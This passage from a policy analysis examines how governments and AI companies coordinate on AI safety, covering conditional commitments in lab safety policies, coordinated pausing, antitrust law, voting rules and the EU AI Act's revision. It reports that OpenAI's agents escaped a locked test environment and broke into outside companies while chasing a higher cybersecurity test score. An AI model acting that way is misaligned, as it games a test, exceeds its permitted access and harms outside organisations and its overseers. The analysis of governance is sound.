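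| Are members barred from acting alone? | No | No | No, according to Xinhua |
| Do they miss a shared aim through bargaining? | Possibly | Possibly, though governments rank safety below access | Too early to tell |

The summits and the UN processes fail the first condition, and neither meets the two conditions that make a failure to agree harmful. The G20 statement and the Paris Call are also far from meeting the conditions. The G20 works by consensus, but ministers can disregard advice they dislike, and the Paris Call covers only those who choose to sign it.

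Governments do have a wide choice of forums. In late June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The United States, having rejected the UN process, got 34 other countries to sign a joint statement on AI at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington. Scharpf excluded groups whose members can easily get the same benefits elsewhere from the joint-decision trap, and governments working on AI are unusually free to choose between forums.

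Free choice of forum also has drawbacks. Participants in the Brookings discussion worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together split the debate into two camps. If each great power works mainly through bodies it leads, the two may seldom negotiate in a forum where either could be asked to make concessions. The world would then lack joint safety rules because the powers could too easily avoid shared forums, and removing vetoes would not solve that problem.

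### Whether the habit of consensus will harden

Governments that always seek consensus while nothing is at stake may insist on it once their decisions start to matter. World Trade Organization members, for example, are allowed to vote when consensus fails, but in practice they let a few objectors block decisions. China also strongly supports consensus in AI governance. CSIS points out that norms made this way would dilute American influence, so Beijing has a reason to defend the practice whatever its effect on safety.

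Technical standards could plausibly turn voluntary texts into real constraints. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments that regulate goods must generally base their rules on relevant international standards. Suppose an international body agrees by consensus that makers of AI-controlled surgical robots should test them for 20 days. A government can still require 90 days, but a trading partner may challenge it to explain why 20 are inadequate. If the robots later become more dangerous, a single member satisfied with the standard can keep it at 20 days. Governments would then need a legal argument to require more than the old text, even though none of them had signed a binding AI treaty. It is an open question whether a standard from Shanghai would count as international under the agreement, which covers goods but not services such as chatbots.

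The vote on the UN panel is evidence against the worry, because governments dropped consensus within six months of using it, over the opposition of the United States. But this was an easy case, since appointing forty experts required the majority to give up almost nothing. A vote on binding rules might have gone differently.

Proposals to reform the summits raise the same issue on a smaller scale. In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues renewed their call for a lasting secretariat, a coordinated agenda, extra technical meetings and two tracks of participation, so that a growing public event doesn't crowd out work on frontier AI. A secretariat could have reminded ministers in Paris of the thresholds they had promised in Seoul, and it could spare them a lot of negotiating by drafting texts. Alanoca and Okolo want civil society to help plan the agenda, and support for participants who can't afford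 to attend the next summit in Geneva.

None of this would give anyone a veto. But a separate track for frontier AI would need a list of members and a decision rule, and the summits have not yet had to settle either. The United States and China would probably both ask for consensus, and agreeing to it would do little harm as long as the track produces only advice. Anyone who wants a majority rule or an expiry date should insist on it before the members make their first binding decision.

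## Agreements among AI companies

An AI company can drop an agreement with its rivals more easily than a government can leave the EU. It risks bad press and perhaps the goodwill of its staff, but not much else. Scharpf's theory covers only groups that are hard to leave. Still, one company can gain something close to a veto without any joint body or vote, because several leading labs have written into their safety policies that how careful they are may depend on how careful the others are.

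### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies' main joint body is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. These six companies fill the board, which has no members from Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. The founders invited companies that build frontier models, care about the models' safety, and are willing to join common projects and share research, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023).

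MediaPost reported that the founders said at the launch they would set up a charter and an executive board. The Forum doesn't appear to have published the board's voting rule. That would be a serious gap if the board could delay a member's model, but the board seems to control only the Forum's own research, publications and budget.

The Frontier Model Forum's members have made their most concrete commitment on warning one another of dangers. In March 2025 all of them signed an information-sharing agreement, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers flaws in models, threats, and worrying new capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. If Meta's testers found a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards, and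 it produced instructions for a nerve agent, the same wording might work on Google's model. A warning would let Google fix the flaw before anyone used it.

The agreement is voluntary and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, "enables" members to share such findings, so a member that withholds one presumably does not violate it. A Forum issue brief distinguishes this sharing, which can be informal, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification.

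In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also began using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). All three lose money from copying, so none of them has to give anything up to cooperate, and Scharpf excluded this kind of cooperation from his theory for that reason. The case doesn't show whether a lab would share a finding that embarrassed it and helped its rivals, which is a harder question.

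### Safety policies that mention rivals

A conditional commitment is a promise to slow down or add safeguards only if rivals do the same. The large labs' safety policies contain weaker forms of this, in which a company promises safeguards but keeps the right to relax them if others are careless. The companies revise these policies often, so the wording below comes from the version named.

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, admit publicly that it was lowering its own safeguards, judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. This last condition limits how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards,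 but the least careful company could determine that limit.

Google DeepMind's clause was broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its reason was that some precautions lose much of their value unless everybody takes them. If one lab guards a dangerous model well and another guards an equally dangerous model poorly, thieves will take the second one.

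Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how such a clause can broaden. In 2023, Anthropic foresaw a "substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was near. By October 2024, the policy required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

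In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. Its promise to delay a dangerous model now applied mainly if it had a significant lead. Rivals' behaviour, which the policy had treated as grounds for an emergency exception less than three years earlier, was now part of its basic structure.

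The argument for these clauses has some merit. A lab that stops alone gives up its influence over the technology and may not reduce the danger by much. But every lab can make the same argument at the same time, and each can then cite the others as its reason for relaxing its commitments.

### One refusal among five

The three companies wrote "may" and "might" rather than "only if all do", so they could still keep their safeguards if a rival dropped its own. The strict version is easier to analyse, though, and shows what the softer wording could lead to.

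Suppose five labs each promise to test their next model for three months if the other four do the same. If one refuses, the other four are free to release their models immediately. The arrangement therefore works like a unanimity rule, even if the lab that refused was only short of money and didn't want to stop the others from testing.

Such promises fail more often than one might expect. Suppose each lab is 90% likely to join and decides independently of the rest. The chance that all five join is

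0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

If the promises take effect once any four have joined, the chance rises to

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

With ten labs, the chance that all join falls to 35%. Letting one lab stay out therefore seems like a small concession that would make an agreement more likely.

Requiring only four of the five labs to join could make each lab less willing to do so. When all five are needed, a lab that refuses knows it will end up in a race. When four are enough, it can hope to be the one that stays out and sells its model while the others test. If this temptation lowers each lab's chance of joining from 90% to below about 73%, at least four labs joining becomes less likely than all five joining was at 90%. This calculation assumes that the labs decide independently, which isn't quite true because they watch each other. Even if four labs join, the pact may do very little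 for safety if they are small and the leader stays out.

A lab that refuses also has less power than a government with a veto in the EU. Its refusal releases the other labs from their promises but can't stop them from testing on their own, though doing so would put them at some disadvantage.

How much is lost depends on what the labs want. In the race described earlier, a lab got 4 by releasing alone and 3 if both tested, so releasing at once was always the better choice. A lab that sincerely means "I'll test if you do" must rank these outcomes differently. Suppose releasing alone is worth only 2 to it, perhaps because it fears an accident. It will then test if the other does (3 rather than 2) and release if the other releases (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Two labs in this position don't need to threaten each other with punishment, but each needs to be sure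 of what the other is doing.

A company's public promise to slow down if all the others do doesn't show whether it would actually slow down. A company that intends to race can make the same promise because it expects another company to refuse.

### An early design for pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more elaborate arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their proposal, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place, and the companies resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

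Under this scheme, one failed test makes every lab wait, whereas under "only if all do" one refusal frees every lab from waiting. A lab that fails would fall much less far behind its rivals than if it paused alone, which gives it a better reason to test honestly. But the rivals would be delayed by a problem in somebody else's model, and the closest competitor, perhaps a week from a release, would have a strong reason to dispute the result or leave the scheme.

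Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, companies pause voluntarily and only public pressure keeps them to it. In the second, they sign a contract to pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of its clients' models fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires them to test and pause. The stricter the version, the harder it is for one company to leave and restart the race. The contract is the most likely to become a trap, since the companies would have to renegotiate it as the technology changed. The legal version is less likely to have this problem because a regulator could change the tests without asking every company.

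The two researchers thought the scheme was promising but saw competition law as a major obstacle. Three years later, the most the companies had done was test each other's models once.

### The cross-testing deal

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic looked for problems such as flattery of users, self-preservation and help with misuse. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, did about as well as its own. Earlier that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools after accusing OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of use, so each company evidently depended on the other's permission for access.

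In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed making the tests regular. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks, and 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news service, summarised the terms in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have searched the other's models for flaws and dangers, with access only to models already on sale. Neither would have kept the other's data.

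The companies didn't sign even these modest terms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage, and attributes this to "a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape". The terms don't show which company backed out or what it objected to. Fear for trade secrets seems an unlikely reason, because the deal excluded unreleased models. Legal risk and rivalry are more likely reasons, though this is a guess.

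Whatever the reason for the failure, this was not a joint-decision trap in Scharpf's sense. Both companies had to agree, as in any contract, but the failure left neither bound by an outdated rule or barred from acting alone. Each could still test its own models and invite outsiders to test them, but each lost a tester with unusual skill and a strong incentive to find faults.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

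On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

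A week after the disclosure, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers soon passed 1,200. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also supported the aim as a company and expected that the world might "at some point in the future" need to slow the pace, according to a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

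The signers wanted a way for everyone to slow down if necessary, but they didn't promise to slow anything themselves. A way to slow down together suits companies in an assurance game. If inspectors could reliably tell whether a lab was training a large model, a lab willing to wait for the others could check that they were waiting too.

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but the other two depend on governments and rivals.

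Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did too. Karpf agreed that commercial pressure drives a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and asked why its chief executive should set the pace.

At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia attended the White House meeting, and that the administration was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism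 and police yourselves". The accord seems to have brought in the lab missing from the Forum's board, but by requiring very little on the pace of development.

On 30 November, Amodei turned to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five principles:

- companies must assess their models' risks;
- outsiders must test and audit them;
- evaluators must work inside the labs;
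- speed limits must prevent AI from improving itself without human control;
- the government must be able to pace the frontier.

He wanted the government to have the power to block risky training, and suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise is unconditional, unlike most of the others, but Anthropic alone would decide when it applied.

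Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that prospects in Congress may improve in January, when the Democrats take control of both houses, but that the White House could still resist.

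Sacks's charge has some merit. If the leading lab finishes a model two months before its nearest rival and each must then wait 90 days, the leader is still two months ahead afterwards. Audits also cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. These advantages are a good reason to ask who would write the details of a rule. But a rule that helps the market leader can still protect the public, so the charge doesn't justify concluding that nobody needs to wait.

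### What competition law allows

AI companies could try to coordinate on safety by contract, without new legislation from Congress. In the United States, however, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement to share warnings about jailbreaks would probably pass this test easily, but a promise by five labs not to release better models before March looks much more like a limit on output.

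A safety motive may not protect an agreement among labs from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

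European law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for some that benefit consumers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the arrangement. Some of the carmakers could have cleaned exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, so the case shows why officials are wary of rivals who set technical standards together.

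On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's lab, now part of SpaceX). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an injunction (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They write that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

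Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs use Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. If courts accept this argument, labs will have a reason not to ask whether a joint safety measure is legal. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So labs can campaign together for a mandatory delay at much less legal risk than if they agreed on one themselves.

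The antitrust exemptions under discussion differ greatly in scope. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill for labs that share information about threats (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Senators also tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The companies have asked for a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). From the left, Hanley and Rao called the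 request "a ruse" and proposed another structure for safety talks (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

When the consumers sued, Congress had enacted no exemption for slowing AI, only narrower ones in other fields. A 2015 law protected companies that exchange information about cyber threats, which is close to what Banks and Schiff want for AI. Companies that register a joint research venture with the government face ordinary rather than triple damages, though this generally doesn't protect an agreement to hold back products. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give the participants a defence against competition suits, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

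Lawyers disagree about how much more legal room the labs need. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether existing law can already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks labs have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests. This seems right for testing and warnings, but the engineers' case makes it look optimistic for an agreement to delay products, unless the government is closely involved.

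### Still a race, and what a mandate would change

The table compares the companies' present arrangements with two that don't exist: an enforceable contract that the signers could change only unanimously, and a minimum waiting period set by law.

| Question | Companies now | Contract among all | Minimum wait set by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must nearly all agree? | Not formally, but one refusal can free the rest | Yes | No, legislators or a regulator decide |
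| Does an old joint rule stay in force? | There is hardly any joint rule | Yes, unless it expires | Yes, until the government changes it |
| Is leaving costly? | Not very | Yes | Yes, a company would have to leave the market |
| Are members barred from acting alone? | No | Only if the contract forbids longer waits | No, they can wait longer |
| Do they miss a shared aim through bargaining? | They may miss one, mostly through competition | Likely once their interests diverge | Companies can lobby but not block |

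The companies are in a race (or, if they mean what they say, an assurance game), not a joint-decision trap. They can act alone and sometimes do. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI paused its training in July and again in September after another escape. It didn't need anyone's permission. The fear of falling behind holds a company back, and that fear would be just as strong if the Forum decided everything by majority.

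Competition law makes a binding pact among AI labs legally dangerous, which helps keep the labs reliant on promises they can easily drop. Without a binding pact, they avoid a joint-decision trap but lack the most obvious way out of the race. A broad exemption would reverse both effects. For example, if five labs signed an enforceable contract to wait exactly 60 days, any one of them could later block a longer wait.

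A legal mandate would end the need for unanimity among the companies, because one lab's refusal would no longer release the others. A waiting period written into a statute could also become outdated, since a minority of senators can usually hold up a bill to change it and the president can veto one. But a worried lab could still wait longer than the legal minimum, and a regulator with the power to adjust the period could do so without a new law.

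A mandate that left the details to the industry would be riskier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already plan a standards body. If Congress required every lab to follow that body's standards, barred states from setting stricter ones, and let the body's members decide by consensus, one lab could keep an outdated standard in force nationwide until Congress intervened.

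## Qualified majority voting as a way out

If one member who is satisfied with an outdated rule can keep it in force, the obvious remedy is to let the other members outvote that member. How much this helps depends on the rule already in force and on whether the outvoted member complies or leaves.

### The five governments take a vote

The five imaginary governments disagree about how long outside testers should have with each new model: A wants 10 days, B 30, C 45, D 60 and E 90. Under unanimity, they can't go above 20 days, because A would refuse. If four votes are enough, the others can pass a rule without A, but they need B. B prefers anything up to 60 days to having no rule, so 60 can pass. If three votes are enough, C, D and E can decide without A or B, and C will accept up to 90.

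They can achieve less if they already have a rule of 20 days. A government with ideal *p* will accept a longer period in place of an existing rule *d* only up to

2*p* − *d* days.

With no rule in place, this limit was 60 days for B and 90 for C. The 20-day rule lowers it to 2 × 30 − 20 = 40 days for B and 70 for C. Each day in the old rule reduces what the next vote can achieve by one day, so an early weak deal limits later ones even when nobody has a veto.

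| Votes needed | Longest period, starting from no rule | Longest period, starting from 20 days | Rules that no vote can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 to 90 days |
| 4 of 5 | 60 | 40 | 30 to 60 days |
| 3 of 5 | 90 | 70 | 45 days only |

The last column shows how easily the group gets stuck. When four votes are needed, a rule of 40 days stays in place unless a government's preferences change, because B won't vote for more and C, D and E won't vote for less. When three votes are enough, the early deal does no lasting harm. The group may move to 70 days or even 90, but A, B and C can then shorten the period again. Only 45 days, the middle government's choice, can't be replaced by a later vote.

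All this assumes that A stays. Suppose the other four adopt 60 days, each government tests only the labs in its own country, and A leaves and goes back to 10. If every country has two labs, the average testing period is (8 × 60 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 50 days, far more than the 20 days the five could have agreed on unanimously. If A has eight of the ten labs, the average is (2 × 60 + 8 × 10) / 10 = 20 days, the same as under the unanimous agreement. If A's labs also build the most capable models, the outcome is worse than under that agreement, because those models get 10 days of testing instead of 20.

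Members can agree to charge any member that leaves. Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland founded a currency union in 1865, and twenty years later they agreed that any country that left must buy back its silver from the others, although silver had lost much of its value. No country left until Switzerland in 1926. Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *I am leaving EU*, think this clause may be why the union lasted so long. But an exit charge only works on existing members, and a government that expects to lose the important votes may never join.

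### The cost of losing and the cost of deciding

Some governments might still accept a majority rule, because unanimity is expensive too. The economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, asked which rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. She has to weigh two costs. The fewer people who must agree, the more often the group will do something that harms her. The more who must agree, the more time and effort the group spends on reaching agreement. If *k* is the number of votes needed, she wants the *k* that minimises

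*C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*),

where *C* is the expected cost of losing votes and *D* the expected cost of deciding.

*C* falls to zero at unanimity, since she can then stop anything that would hurt her. *D* rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If a group needs seven votes out of ten and one member demands too much for its support, the others can turn to somebody else. If they need all ten, each member has a monopoly on something the rest can't do without, and it pays to be stubborn. Here is what this might look like for the club of ten governments, with invented numbers:

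| Votes needed | Cost of losing votes | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| 7 | 24 | 15 | 39 |
| 8 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| 9 | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Requiring eight votes gives the lowest total burden. But if losing a vote hurt five times as much, the total for nine votes would be 40 + 30 = 70, while unanimity would stay at 60. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expected people to want something close to unanimity when a decision could take away their property, and to accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. They add that a person who can't get that protection may prefer no collective decisions on the subject.

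Governments would disagree about what kind of subject AI is. A country without a frontier lab would see a vote on testing periods as ordinary regulation of an imported product, while for the United States the same vote could delay its most valuable companies. Members would therefore know in advance who would usually lose, so the theory gives no single best voting rule for an AI body.

### Votes that the losers must choose to obey

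Buchanan and Tullock wrote about citizens, who have to obey laws they voted against, but governments often don't have to comply with international decisions they opposed. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) modelled voting when no court or police force can make the losing side comply. They found that unanimity is the best available rule much more often in this case than when decisions can be enforced.

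In the model, a group of governments decides on a series of yes-or-no proposals. A proposal works only if every member carries it out. It then gives each member the same benefit, but the cost of carrying it out is below that benefit for some members and above it for others, and each member knows only its own cost. No government knows in advance whether it will favor or oppose future proposals. A government that refuses to carry out a majority decision avoids the cost now but loses all future cooperation.

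Suppose each proposal brings every member 10 and costs supporters 4 and opponents 24. With five members, it's worth going ahead if four are in favour, because they gain 4 × 6 = 24 and the opponent loses 14. With three in favour it isn't, because the gain is 18 and the loss 28. The ideal rule is therefore four votes out of five. But the opponent must choose between accepting a loss of 14 and refusing. It will accept only if

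14 ≤ *U* × *δ* / (1 − *δ*),

where *U* is what cooperation brings it in an average year and *δ* is how much it values next year compared with this one. If *U* is 2 and *δ* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 18 and the government obeys. If *δ* is 0.8, it is only 8 and the government refuses. Four votes out of five is then useless, and the best rule that members will actually follow is unanimity, under which nobody is asked to act against its own interest.

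When enforcement is weak, raising the voting threshold from, say, 60% to 80% doesn't make outvoted governments more likely to comply. A government loses votes less often under the higher threshold, but when it does lose, it gains just as much from refusing to comply as before. Only unanimity removes that temptation, because no government can then be outvoted.

In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, the working version of the article, Maggi and Morelli (2003) predict that majority voting is easier to sustain in groups with stable governments and frequent decisions, because both make the future matter more. They also expect it to suit groups whose members usually agree, because these groups have the most to lose if cooperation ends. A group may sensibly use majority voting for technical matters and unanimity for sensitive ones, as the EU does. Side payments to the losers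 would widen the range of cases in which majority voting works.

International AI bodies look like poor candidates for qualified majority voting on most of these counts. The summits meet about once a year, American policy on AI governance has reversed between administrations, and members disagree about how dangerous AI is. Giving governments vetoes in a future AI treaty might therefore not be a design mistake, because the losing side would ignore a majority decision anyway.

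The model fits AI badly in one important way, because the two economists assume that all members start out alike, whereas everybody knows which countries have the leading labs. They suspect that with unequal members, the best rule would sometimes give a veto only to the powerful ones, who lose least if the organisation breaks up. They didn't prove this, but the UN Security Council fits it rather well. They do relax the assumption that everyone must take part, and find that if a measure can work with fewer members, a group with weak enforcement does best to let those in favour go ahead without the rest.

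### Whether majority rules produce more decisions

Sommerer and colleagues, in *Decision-making in international organizations*, tested how voting rules affected the number of decisions made by a random sample of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011, including the EU, the World Health Organization and the African Union. They counted the decisions each organisation's main body adopted every year and compared them with that organisation's own earlier counts, since the EU passes hundreds of decisions a year and the International Whaling Commission about a dozen. They scored the voting rules from 0 upwards, with higher scores where members could decide more by majority.

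More majority voting was associated with more decisions in the long run. An increase in the majority voting score from 0.12 (the lowest quarter of the organisations) to 0.37 (the highest quarter) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the index of long-term output. The index is logarithmic, so this doesn't mean 14% more decisions. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting.

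The estimated short-run effect was positive, at 0.27, but its standard error was 0.29, so the true effect could easily be zero. Organisations that already voted a lot became more productive soon after they extended voting, while those that had relied on consensus became less productive at first. Organisations that had handed no powers to independent bodies also did not get the long-run benefit. An AI network that switched from consensus to voting would be in the less promising group in both comparisons.

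Voting rules also affected how useful outsiders were. When organisations gave scientists, companies and campaigners more access, their long-term index fell by 0.17 if they had little majority voting and rose by 0.24 if they had the most. The researchers think this is because majority voting makes it harder for one government to block what outsiders contribute.

These results need some caution because the researchers counted decisions, so a hundred empty resolutions count for more than one good treaty. They compared each organisation with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between organisations such as the EU and the whaling commission. But governments may extend majority voting just when they have started to agree more, in which case they would have produced more decisions under any rule.

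A formal right to vote may also change little. Lockwood Payton (2010) points out that almost all international organisations have voting rules in their charters, but often decide without a vote. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decisions by consensus. This is some evidence against Maggi and Morelli's belief that organisations move from unanimity to majority voting and hardly ever back, since consensus works much like unanimity if members never call a vote.

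### The EU's AI Act, a trap with a majority rule

European AI law comes closer to Scharpf's conditions than anything else in the field. The AI Act binds all 27 member states. Article 50 of the EU treaty guarantees that a state can leave within two years, but Britain's experience has not encouraged others to do so. The Act also partly pre-empts national law, so governments generally can't add their own requirements for an AI system that already meets the Act's. They may still protect workers more strictly, and the Act doesn't cover military uses. An outdated rule would therefore stay in force, and a worried government could do little about it at home.

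The missing condition is unanimity. According to the Council of the EU's *'I/A' Item Note* (2026), the Commission proposed the Act's 2025–26 revision under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. That article covers the single market, and the Council decides on proposals made under it by qualified majority.

The EU's two thresholds, 55% of the states and 65% of the population, protect small and large states respectively. The fifteen smallest states meet the first threshold but have only about 14% of the population. The five largest have roughly two-thirds of the population but are too few of the 27 states. So neither group can pass a law on its own. Blocking a law is also hard. Even Germany, with almost a fifth of the population, would need at least three other states to do it.

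The revision began with delays to technical standards. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following these standards. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules.

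The Commission wanted the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to start applying six or twelve months after it declared the standards ready, with latest dates in case that never happened. Parliament's committees rejected this as too uncertain and asked for fixed dates, by 101 votes to 9, as PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* reports. The Council also supported fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as toys and medical devices.

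The two institutions had agreed on the dates by April 2026 but still failed to pass them. Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that talks broke down after twelve hours on the night of 28 April because Parliament wanted to leave AI in many products mainly to those products' own safety laws. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, supported easier rules for industrial AI. Parliament's own lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, warned that a complete shift to product laws would split the Act into twelve separate systems.

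The consequences of not reaching a deal were unusually clear. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explained that the later dates would apply only if the EU adopted them before 2 August. Otherwise the old rules would start on that day, with the standards still missing. Hardly any of the negotiators wanted this. They reached a deal on 7 May, just over a week after the talks had collapsed. *EU Digital Omnibus deal*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, attributed the speed to the approaching date.

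Both sides got something from the deal, which includes a way to limit the Act where a product law already has similar requirements and spares machinery from overlapping rules. It also bans AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Employment and health ministers gave the Council's final approval on 29 June, about seven months after the proposal and five weeks before the deadline.

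Under the European farm policy, by contrast, the subsidies continued by default, so the states that gained from them could wait. In 2026 waiting would have hurt nearly everyone, including the governments and manufacturers that were asking for more. The majority rule also mattered, because under unanimity Germany alone could have held up the delay until the others exempted its manufacturers. Germany still got part of what it wanted through allies in Parliament, which can veto such laws even when individual member states cannot.

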